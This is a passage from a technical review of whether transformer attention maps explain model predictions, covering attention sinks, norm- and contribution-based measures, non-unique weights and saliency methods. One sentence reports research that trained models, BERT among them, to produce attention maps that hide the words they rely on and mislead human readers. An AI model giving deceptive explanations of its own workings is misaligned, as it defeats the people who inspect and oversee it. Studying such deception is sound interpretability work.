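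Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator is a "no-op", which a head performs when its usual function does not apply. In the head linking objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator. To test this explanation, they took the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to separators becomes high, these gradients were very small for separators, so slightly more or less attention to them would hardly have changed the output. Clark and colleagues found less support for another possible explanation, that separators collect a summary of the text for other positions to use. A separator would have to attend to the whole text to build such a summary, but separators gave more than 90 per cent of their attention to themselves and each other.

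Kobayashi and colleagues explained how a token can receive so much attention and contribute so little to a head's output. On 992 passages from the same data, they compared the weight on each token with the length of f(x). The Spearman correlation was −0.69 for separators, so the heads that attend to separators most tend to have the shortest vectors for them. It was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Short vectors also account for the small gradients. The derivative of the error with respect to αᵢⱼ is the dot product of f(xⱼ) with the gradient at the head's output, which is small when f(xⱼ) is short.

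The lengths vary among ordinary words too. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors (the correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75), while the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). Common words such as "the" therefore seem to contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter, and a map of the weights exaggerates their role. The exaggeration is modest compared with that for separators, since the lengths within a head typically differ from their average by only about 22 per cent.

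Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from the decoder's attention to the source text in German-to-English translation models, and measured their error rate against human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent when they chose the source word with the largest weight and 25.0 when they chose the one with the longest weighted vector. Two dedicated alignment programs scored 28.4 and 21.0. Part of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which received large weights but had short vectors. The attention figures above come from the row of the attention map where the English word is already the input. In the row where the model chooses the word, the best error rates were 47.7 for weights and 41.4 for vectors, so using the right row reduced errors more than taking vector length into account.

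### The first token in decoders

In decoders, the first token usually receives the surplus attention. Vig and Belinkov found this in GPT-2, and the effect is stronger in larger models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token.

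The name "attention sink" comes from an attempt to save memory. A decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them for every new word. One way to save memory in a long conversation is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, the perplexity was 5,158, which means that the model had stopped working. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, it was still only 5.60, which suggests that the model needs tokens in those positions but that it hardly matters which ones.

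The lost tokens carry little content, but removing them changes the attention weights on the remaining tokens, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to this change. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to a first token whose value vector is almost zero, and 0.10 to the rest of the text. The first token's key keeps the head's output small by drawing weight away from the other tokens. Without the first token, the softmax scales up the remaining weights until they sum to 1, and the output becomes about ten times as large.

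They also explain sinks through the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. In a decoder, every later position can attend to the first token, so training can easily lead heads to put unneeded attention there.

*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but supplies little content. The survey finds sinks in many kinds of transformer, including image models, where patches of plain background act as sinks. An attention map cannot distinguish a sink from an important token, because it shows how much attention each token receives but not how much content it supplies.

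### Why models form sinks

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. In Llama-3-8B, the share was 99 per cent on ordinary text and 91 per cent on random strings of tokens, which rules out an explanation based on meaning. The first token in this model has a very large hidden state but short key and value vectors. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

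They then trained models of about 60 million parameters with modified attention. In one version, every head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved to that key in 73 per cent of heads and vanished from the first token, and the model predicted text as well as before. A sink can therefore function without passing on any content. Another version replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each pair of positions separately, so the weights need not sum to 1. This reduced the share of heads with a sink from 18 to 0.4 per cent. When the sigmoid weights had to sum to 1, the share rose to 30 per cent. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid without this constraint reduced the share from 45 to 2.5 per cent, with slightly worse predictions (a loss of 3.10 against 3.07). The requirement that weights sum to 1 is a major cause of sinks, at least in models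 of these sizes.

Barbero and colleagues asked what a model gains from attention sinks. Repeated mixing makes positions more and more alike, as attention rollout also suggests. A head that attends mostly to a sink adds little to this mixing because it moves little information between words. They changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. When they removed the start token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. Removing a token that the model normally receives may also disturb it in other ways, so mixing may not explain the whole difference.

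One of Gemma's heads attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head contributes a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second. A bright first column in its map therefore means only that there was no apostrophe. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax models cannot avoid sinks in tasks that depend on a trigger.

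If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report both trends. Gu and colleagues measured sinks on sequences of 64 tokens and found a clear trend with size in only one of five model families. They found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters. The two explanations are compatible, since the softmax forces surplus attention to go somewhere and the model may benefit when that attention goes to a token that adds little.

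Attention sinks form differently in different architectures. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest GPT-2, where tokens in the second half of a text give the first position 56 per cent of their attention in layers 4 to 11. Every query in GPT-2 includes a learned constant, and the key at the first position matches it unusually well. Setting the constant to zero lowered the share to 25 per cent. Replacing the first position's position vector with the second's lowered it to 2 per cent, while blanking out the first word left it at 56. Much of the weight on the first position therefore depends neither on the word there nor on the word that attends to it. Many other models form sinks without such a constant in their queries.

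The layer where a sink forms can also vary with the prompt. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) describes a test of Qwen3 in which sinks formed at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for forty. The largest difference between two texts' attention maps at layer 5 may therefore be that only one has formed a sink.

### Models with fewer sinks

Several designs give a head another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's output Y by a gate:

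Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W_θ)

X holds the hidden states that enter the layer, W_θ is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to. Adding the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent. It also improved predictions, lowering the perplexity of a 15-billion-parameter model from 6.03 to 5.76.

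Maps from a gated model are easier to look at but not necessarily easier to interpret. The attention weights still sum to 1, so a head with a closed gate still shows attention to some words. In an ordinary decoder, readers can tell from a bright first column that a head may be idle, but in a gated model they need the gate values, which the map doesn't show.

In an unmodified decoder, the causal mask lets the start token attend only to itself, so its hidden state contains no information about the prompt. Even an attention weight of 0.8 on this token cannot pass on anything about the text. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, kept the start token as a sink but lifted the mask for it in a single layer, so that it could attend to the entire prompt. Average accuracy on four image-and-text tests rose from 77.3 to 78.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, and some of the attention moved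 from the start token to words and image patches.

### Cropping the sink out

On a heat map, a sink produces one strong column and leaves the rest almost blank. Many people therefore leave the sink out and rescale the other weights. *A Primer in BERTology*, a 2020 review, argues against drawing conclusions only from attention between words if special tokens matter when the model runs. Llama 2 collapses without its first tokens, which shows that such tokens can matter a great deal.

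The following invented example has one head and three positions, the first of which is a sink.

| Position | Weight | Transformed value vector | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | (2, 1) | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.11 |

The output is the sum of the weighted vectors, (0.32, 0.05), with a length of 0.32. Cropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights gives positions 2 and 3 weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These weights rank the two positions correctly, but a head with them would produce (2, 0.25), which is about six times as long. The cropped map therefore makes the head look much more active than it is.

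### Contribution weights

The lengths in the table correct the overestimate of the sink, but they ignore direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector points along the output. With oᵢ for the output and vⱼ for the transformed value vector, the contribution of position j is

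cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, αᵢⱼ vⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

The angle brackets stand for the dot product and the double bars for length, so the contribution is the product of the attention weight, the relative norm and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. Contributions sum to 1, but some can be negative, which means that the position's value vector points partly in the opposite direction to the output.

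| Position | Weight | Relative norm | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | 0.80 | 0.31 | −0.99 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 6.17 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 6.90 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

Position 1 has four fifths of the attention but a negative contribution. For a layer with many heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the combined output of all the heads as oᵢ. A head therefore gets low or negative contributions if its output is small or opposes the output of the other heads. Attention weights, by contrast, sum to 1 in every head, however little the head adds to the combined output.

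They tested the measure on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using mathematics problems and educational web pages. In each head they ranked the tokens by their average contribution to later positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded the change in perplexity. If a ranking is good, perplexity should rise when the highest-ranked tokens are removed but stay about the same when the lowest-ranked ones are. They compared the size of the contribution, ignoring its sign, with the raw weight, the weight times the norm, and that product divided by the length of the output. On the mathematics problems, contributions gave the best ranking for every model and removal rate, and raw weights usually gave the worst. Taking direction into account improved the ranking more than taking length into account. The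 measures came in broadly the same order on the web pages.

These tests left sink tokens in place, which affected the results. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, ranking tokens by raw weight put the sinks at the top, and removing them wrecked the models at once. Ranking by contribution put them lower, and performance fell more gradually. But in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the measures rated some sinks as unimportant. Removing those sinks hurt the model early, so a token can be necessary even if its contribution is small.

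They also measured how well parts of the formula predict the full contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives R², the share of the variance in contributions that a linear fit explains.

| Predictor | All tokens | First token only | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × relative norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
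| Relative norm × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Over all tokens, raw weights explain only about 5 per cent of the variance in contributions, mostly because of the sink, which is the first token. Without it, they explain 45 per cent. Norms help most when the sink is included, because they correct for its short vector. Among the other tokens, direction helps more. For the first token, the weight is almost irrelevant, and the contribution depends on the length and direction of the vector. Since the contribution is by definition the product of the three factors, the table cannot show that contributions are faithful. The evidence for that has to come from the removal tests, which concern what happens inside the layers and not which input words matter.

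### Idle or suppressing?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone claim that a sink actively suppresses information, whereas most accounts treat it as a place to put attention so that the head does nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Many small weights on these other vectors could add up to a drift in their shared direction. They suggest that the sink cancels this drift.

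Suppose the sink's weight in the three-position example varies while the other two positions share the rest in a ratio of three to one. If the sink's vector were zero, the output would keep shrinking as the sink's weight rose to 1. With the vector (−0.1, 0), the output is shortest when the sink's weight is about 0.95, where its length is 0.012, compared with 0.1 at a weight of 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in Llama, where the shortest outputs occur at sink weights well below 1.

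They also shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 without changing how much attention it received. Perplexity rose steadily, so this short vector does affect the predictions. It is less certain that suppression is the reason. A trained network may come to depend on any vector it regularly receives, much as recurrent classifiers did worse when Vashishth and colleagues imposed equal weights only after training. The small models of Gu and colleagues learned just as well with a sink whose value was exactly zero, so a sink can be useful without opposing the other tokens, although in Llama it seems to oppose them. Either way, a large weight on the first token does not mean that the model is using that token's meaning.

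### The rest of the layer

These contributions still leave out the residual connection. Suppose that in the example the position's previous vector is (1, 2) and the layer has no other heads. The new vector is then (1.32, 2.05). As fractions of the new vector's length, measured along its direction, the previous vector contributes 0.91 and the three attended positions contribute −0.02, 0.07 and 0.04. A map of the head's weights does not show the previous vector's contribution.

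Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended their norm analysis to this step and to layer normalisation in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). Layer normalisation recentres each hidden state and rescales it to a standard size by dividing the whole vector by one number. Once that number is known, each position's part can be normalised separately, and the parts still add up to the result, apart from a constant. They found that mixing between positions affects the hidden states of BERT-like models less than researchers had assumed. This may be why a model often still performs well after its learned attention patterns are removed.

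The finding is compatible with the heavy mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT's last layer, because small changes accumulate across layers. If every layer replaced a fifth of a position's content with content from other positions, about 7 per cent (0.8¹²) of the original content would remain after twelve layers.

### Through several layers

ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in 2022, is one of three later methods that trace these contributions through the whole model. It splits the output of the attention step, including the residual connection and the normalisation, into one vector per position, and gives a larger share to positions whose vectors lie closer to the output. It then multiplies the tables of shares from successive layers, as attention rollout does, but it measures the shares for each text instead of using the raw weights and a fixed half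 for the residual connection. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that distance cannot show whether a position reinforces the output or opposes it.

GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues (2022), uses vector lengths and extends the analysis to the second residual connection and the second normalisation, which surround the feed-forward layer, but leaves out the feed-forward computation itself. It also multiplies tables of shares across layers, which loses the directions of the vectors. If a word reaches a deep position by two routes, as (1, 0) and as (−1, 0), the two vectors cancel in the model, but a method based on shares counts both as contributions.

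DecompX (2023), from the same group, avoids this by keeping a separate vector for each input word at every position instead of reducing the vectors to shares. It passes all of these vectors through every layer. The activation function in the feed-forward layer is not linear, so it can't simply be applied to each word's vector separately and the results added up. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through zero that gives the correct value for the current input, and then splits that value among the words. It continues through the final classifier, so each word receives a positive or negative score for each class. Unlike rollout, it can therefore give different explanations for the classes "positive" and "negative".

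All of these methods treat the attention weights as fixed and trace what each word passes on under them. But a word can also affect the output by changing the weights, through its query or key. In "not good", "not" might affect the output partly by redirecting attention. Sinks are an extreme case. Their value vectors are short and their contributions small, yet Llama 2 stopped working once it lost the first few tokens' keys and values.

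## Can the attention weights change while the prediction stays the same?

Explaining a label by the large attention weight on "superb" assumes that very different weights would have changed the output. The search for adversarial weights had already cast doubt on this assumption for recurrent classifiers. For transformers, no search is needed, because Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets of weights give a head exactly the same output once a text is long enough.

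### More weights than dimensions

Consider one head of BERT-base and one row of its map for a text of 512 tokens. The head's output is a weighted sum of 512 value vectors, each with only 64 entries. Now add a change δⱼ to the weight of each position j. The output stays the same if

Σⱼ δⱼ vⱼ = 0

where vⱼ is the value vector at position j. This amounts to 64 equations, one for each entry. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the changes must sum to zero, which is one more equation. With 512 unknowns and 65 linear equations, at least 512 − 65 = 447 independent changes satisfy them all.

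The new weights must also be positive. The softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so scaling a change down far enough keeps the new weights positive. The head's output stays the same, and so does everything that later layers compute from it.

An attention head can give the same output with very different weights. For example, if a head has three positions whose value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) give an output of 0.80 + 0.20 = 1. The weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) give 0.10 + 0.90, which is also 1, even though the middle word now has the least weight instead of the most.

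The proof has two limits that matter when reading a map. First, with 65 tokens or fewer, the equations usually have no solution except zero, so the single sentences that people like to show as heat maps normally have only one possible set of weights. Second, if a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights can hardly fall, so a large change is possible only if a mixture of the other tokens' value vectors nearly reproduces that token's own.

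### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They split each row into two perpendicular parts, one of which contributes nothing when multiplied by the value vectors. The other part is the effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4), which again gives an output of 1. These numbers sum to 0.6, and in larger cases some can be negative, so they are no longer shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects to this and proposes a different correction, which gives unique weights that still sum to 1.

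On Wikipedia passages, the correlation between raw and effective attention in BERT fell as the passages got longer. The middle-layer peak in raw attention to separator tokens was absent from effective attention, which fits the finding that these tokens have short value vectors.

In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested this more widely. They trained BERT-base on five classification and similarity tasks and used a small image-recognition network to sort 1,000 attention maps per task by visual pattern. Vertical stripes usually mean attention to the start and separator tokens, while blocks mean attention within one of two sentences.

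| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (RTE) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

In the last layer, the separator no longer dominated when effective attention replaced raw attention, except in the sentiment task, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more attention. Attention to the start token hardly changed, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found that this token, like the separator, contributed little. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention over raw attention because only the effective part affects the output.

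The size of the change is puzzling for the paraphrase data, because the texts in the sample that Brunner and colleagues used average 58 tokens, and the two kinds of attention should normally be identical below 64 tokens. Padding is one possible reason. If blank tokens filled every text up to the maximum of 128, the attention weights could vary in ways that the words alone would not allow.

Effective attention is also limited as an explanation because it doesn't show which of the equivalent maps the head used. It depends only on the value vectors and the head's output, which are the same for all of those maps. Suppose that "superb" and "excellent" have identical value vectors, and that the head gives "superb" a weight of 0.8 and "excellent" almost nothing. Effective attention gives each about 0.4. This may explain an example that Sun and Marasović present as a success, where effective attention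 from the word "new" highlights every mention of "antibiotics". Repeated words tend to have similar value vectors, so the calculation would spread weight over all of them even if the head had attended to only one.

### Which alternatives could the model produce?

Brunner and colleagues allowed any positive weights that sum to 1, but a head can produce only weights that come from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this is a real restriction. The scores before the softmax form the table QKᵀ. Each key has 64 entries, so the rank of this table (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most 64.

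One experiment used a one-layer transformer trained on film reviews, and a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. For each review, 1,000 alternative attention maps were constructed that leave the head's output unchanged, and the softmax was inverted to find the scores each map would need. Every score matrix had a rank above 64, so 64-dimensional queries and keys could not have produced any of these maps.

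This is weaker evidence than it looks, because randomly chosen tables almost never have a low rank, just as randomly chosen points almost never lie on a given line. Counting how many numbers are free to change is more informative. If the keys for a text stay fixed, a position can change its weights only through its query, which has 64 entries. The head's output is also determined by 64 entries, so almost any small change to the query changes the output. If the keys can change too, a new query can usually offset their effect and keep the output the same. Equivalent maps within the limit on rank therefore exist for long texts, but they need queries and keys that the trained model does not compute for those texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise conclude that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but still not unique.

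The alternative weights also differ from text to text because the value vectors differ. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that heads with different query-key matrices cannot replace one another on every possible input. If two attention layers always give the same output, they must use the same maps, apart from heads that cancel out or duplicate each other. This result covers only attention, and in a full transformer the feed-forward layers and the other attention layers can also make up for a different map.

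### Shuffled maps and averaged maps

None of this shows how much a trained model depends on its attention weights in practice. Vashishth and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights in BERT models trained to classify single texts or pairs of texts, and in a transformer trained to translate English into German. They shuffled one layer, then two, and so on. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification, where shuffling had hardly affected recurrent models. In the translation model, shuffling the decoder's attention to the source text was especially harmful because it almost cut the decoder off from the source.

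Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, reached an apparently opposite result. For each head, they averaged the attention maps over all the texts in a task's training set and used this average in place of the head's own map for every text. They tested the base and large versions of three pretrained encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They kept the encoders frozen and trained a small classifier on the hidden states of all their layers. With every map replaced, scores on six tasks fell by only 8 per cent on average. Replacing the maps in just the half of the heads that seemed to depend least on them usually made no major difference and sometimes improved scores.

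An 8 per cent drop means little without knowing how well the model does with no attention at all. Hassid and colleagues also report scores for RoBERTa-base with all attention weights set to zero, from which one can calculate how much of attention's benefit the averaged maps preserve.

| Task | Own maps | Averaged maps | No attention | Benefit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
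| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Names of people and places (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

The percentages are rough where the scores are close together, but the tasks clearly differ. Labelling names and parts of speech depends mostly on neighbouring words, which a fixed map can supply. Inference requires comparing particular words in two sentences, and the averaged maps preserve only about a quarter of the benefit on that task. The modest average drop therefore partly reflects how well the classifier does on some tasks without any attention.

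The two studies' results are compatible because averaging a map disrupts it much less than shuffling it. About 90 per cent of the averaged maps had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40 per cent put most of their weight on the start or separator tokens. Averaging preserves these patterns, and Hassid and colleagues also moved the separators to fixed positions so that they would line up. Shuffling destroys the patterns and gives later layers mixtures they have never received. Hassid and colleagues also trained their classifier on the altered hidden states, while the shuffled models were not trained further. The weights therefore affect the prediction, but much of their useful pattern is the same for every text.

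Fixed maps also work for some heads in models that generate text. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) reports that giving a quarter of the heads fixed average patterns during training raised perplexity by less than 1 per cent in models with up to a billion parameters. However, Hassid and colleagues found that averaging the maps reduced performance more in models that were better to begin with. They also measured scores over whole datasets, which can stay the same even when predictions for individual texts change.

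Heat maps of many heads therefore probably do little to explain why one review received a different label from another. If the average map would work just as well, the difference in labels must come from the value vectors, which still depend on the words, or from other heads.

### Bracket languages

In a language model, nobody knows in advance what the right attention map looks like. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a task with an obvious candidate. The texts are strings of nested brackets such as "([])", and the model predicts the next bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, it has to identify the last unmatched opening bracket. A natural solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

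Wen and colleagues proved that the task does not require them. Their theorem concerns a two-layer transformer whose first layer supplies each bracket's type and nesting depth. To predict perfectly at every length, the second layer's attention must let each matched pair of brackets cancel out. Otherwise, a text could contain thousands of copies of the pair, and their combined remainder would outweigh the contribution of the unmatched bracket. This requirement restricts the attention map very little. The attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must differ by the same amount whichever position is attending, and this is sufficient if the value vectors and feed-forward network are suitable.

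Even equal weights meet the condition. Suppose the text so far is "([]". The value vector for "]" can be the opposite of the one for "[", so the two cancel in the sum and only the vector for "(" is left. From this, the feed-forward network computes that ")" is the closing bracket that can come next. The attention map shows the same weight on every bracket, so readers cannot infer this calculation from it.

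Training also produced varied maps. Wen and colleagues trained small models with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, starting from 40 different sets of random values. All of the models predicted the closing bracket with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their maps did not pick out the last unmatched bracket. They compared pairs of maps by adding up the squared differences between corresponding cells. For one test string, the average total was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for pairs of random maps. When they fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so a more restricted architecture can make the maps much more alike. Models with attention fixed at equal weights reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

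An attention map can also look meaningful but be irrelevant to the model's task. In another experiment, models learned to copy their input, which requires only the current bracket. Some had heads that attended neatly to closing brackets, but these patterns had nothing to do with copying, which the residual connection can do without attention.

These solutions also exist in larger models, since a wider network can contain the same calculation and extra layers can pass it on unchanged. (The proof that the condition is sufficient uses a slightly different order of steps within a layer from GPT's, but the varied maps also appeared in models with the standard order.) This doesn't show that a large language model would learn such a solution. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes an artificial task that many different attention patterns solve equally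 well, yet training consistently found the one that concentrates on a few positions. Similar grammatical heads have also appeared in several separately trained language models. Wen and colleagues accept that interpretable patterns can emerge, but their result means that good performance on a task doesn't guarantee them.

### What non-uniqueness rules out

If several maps are compatible with the same output, no single map shows that the model had to attend to "superb" to call the review positive. On similar grounds, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that researchers should use maps to form hypotheses and then test them by removing heads.

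Even when other weights could produce the same prediction, the attention map is still an accurate record of one step in the computation, because researchers read the weights directly from the running model. In the bracket model with equal attention, the head does weight all brackets equally, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use their structure, which the value vectors and the feed-forward network handle. Models can also be deliberately trained to produce misleading maps. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including BERT, whose maps hid the words the models relied on and misled human readers.

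Even unique weights would not reliably measure how much each word affects the prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a version of their classifier with 512-entry value vectors, in which a head's output determines its weights for texts of up to about 380 tokens. It was at least as accurate as the ordinary version on most of their ten datasets. But a large weight in that model can still fall on a short value vector, or on a position that carries information from other words.

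## Do the weights pick out the words that a prediction depends on?

A heat map could still highlight the right words even if its weights measure something other than importance, as long as heads usually put large weights on words that matter for some other reason. Whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words is therefore worth testing separately. Researchers either compare the weights with scores from other methods or delete the highlighted words and record how the output changes.

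### What the weights leave out of a simple classifier

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a classifier small enough to analyse mathematically. It has one attention layer, no residual connection and no feed-forward layer, and it predicts from the start token's attention. With one head, its output is

f = Σₜ αₜ (θ · vₜ)

where αₜ is the weight on token t, vₜ its value vector and θ the output layer. This is the score of the recurrent classifiers with value vectors in place of hidden states, and the attention map again omits the second factor. A positive f means a positive review, so the sign of θ · vₜ determines whether a word counts for or against that label.

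They then derived what other methods compute in this model. The gradient of f with respect to a word's input vector reflects changes to both its value vector and its key. Taking the dot product of this gradient with the input vector, a common method called gradient × input, gives

αₜ [(θ · vₜ) + aₜ (θ · vₜ − f)]

where aₜ is the attention score before the softmax. The term αₜ (θ · vₜ) is the word's contribution to the output. The rest comes from the word's influence on its own weight, since giving a word more attention raises f only if its θ · vₜ is above the weighted average.

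LIME, a perturbation method, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the text, replaces random words with an "unknown" token, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present, and each word's coefficient is its score. For long texts of distinct words, Lopardo and colleagues proved that this score is approximately

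1.5 × [αₜ (θ · vₜ) − α′ₜ (θ · v′ₜ)]

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the weight and value vector of the unknown token at the same position. LIME therefore measures a word against its replacement, and a different replacement can give a different score.

The table applies these formulas to three words of a long review, using invented numbers. The output for the whole review is −0.2, the scores before the softmax are 0.92, 0.41 and 0, and the unknown token contributes nothing.

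| Word | Attention weight | θ · v | Gradient × input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |
| dull | 0.03 | −3 | −0.124 | −0.135 |
| fun | 0.02 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.060 |

The attention map ranks "the" first, although the value vector for "the" has no effect on the output. The other two methods rank "dull" first and give it a negative score.

Lopardo and colleagues show a similar case in a trained model, using the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Every method gave "questionable" a high score, but "popular" scored highest in the attention maps. Only LIME and gradient × input showed that "questionable" counted against a positive label.

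αₜ appears in all the formulas, which also explains why attention often agrees partly with the other methods. This link may not hold in deeper models. Lopardo and colleagues checked one negative review with a six-layer classifier, using the first layer's attention averaged over its heads. The correlation with LIME was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. Attention roughly tracked how much a word mattered in this review but not in which direction, though a single review cannot establish much about deep models.

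### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers should use attention to find the words that a prediction depends on. They observed that most papers in the debate aim to identify the input words that mattered most for a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input-saliency methods, which score words by their effect on the output, were designed for this task. They usually cover the whole computation from the input vectors to the predicted label, whereas attention weights describe only one step. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

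They distinguish sensitivity, which a plain gradient measures, from saliency, which is how much the actual word contributed. Gradient × input estimates saliency but, like a plain gradient, it can fail when the model is very confident. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank input b and moving to the real input x in m small steps:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

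The sum collects the gradients along the way, including those from before the model became confident.

Using attention weights instead of a simple gradient saves a little time, because the model computes the weights anyway. Bastings and Filippova answer this argument for attention by noting that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Later measurements support them. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed explanations of film-review classifications by Llama-3.1-8B. Attention took 0.31 seconds per review, gradient × input 0.63 and integrated gradients 6.45. Value zeroing, which blanks one token's value vectors at a time and measures the effect, took 45 seconds.

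Bibal and colleagues add that since a model learns attention weights to improve its performance, it would be useful if the weights could also explain the model. This usefulness isn't evidence that they do. The paper also says that the debate has led to methods for making the weights more faithful.

Bastings and Filippova accept that understanding the role of attention is a legitimate aim, as in research on what particular heads do, which saliency scores for input words cannot replace. They also mention an experiment by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with attention maps trained on words that humans had marked. Such maps can be useful even if they don't faithfully explain the model.

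Saliency methods disagree among themselves, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Lopardo and colleagues concluded in a 2025 talk that, even for the one-layer classifier, the methods differ greatly and there is no clear choice to recommend.

### Methods that disagree

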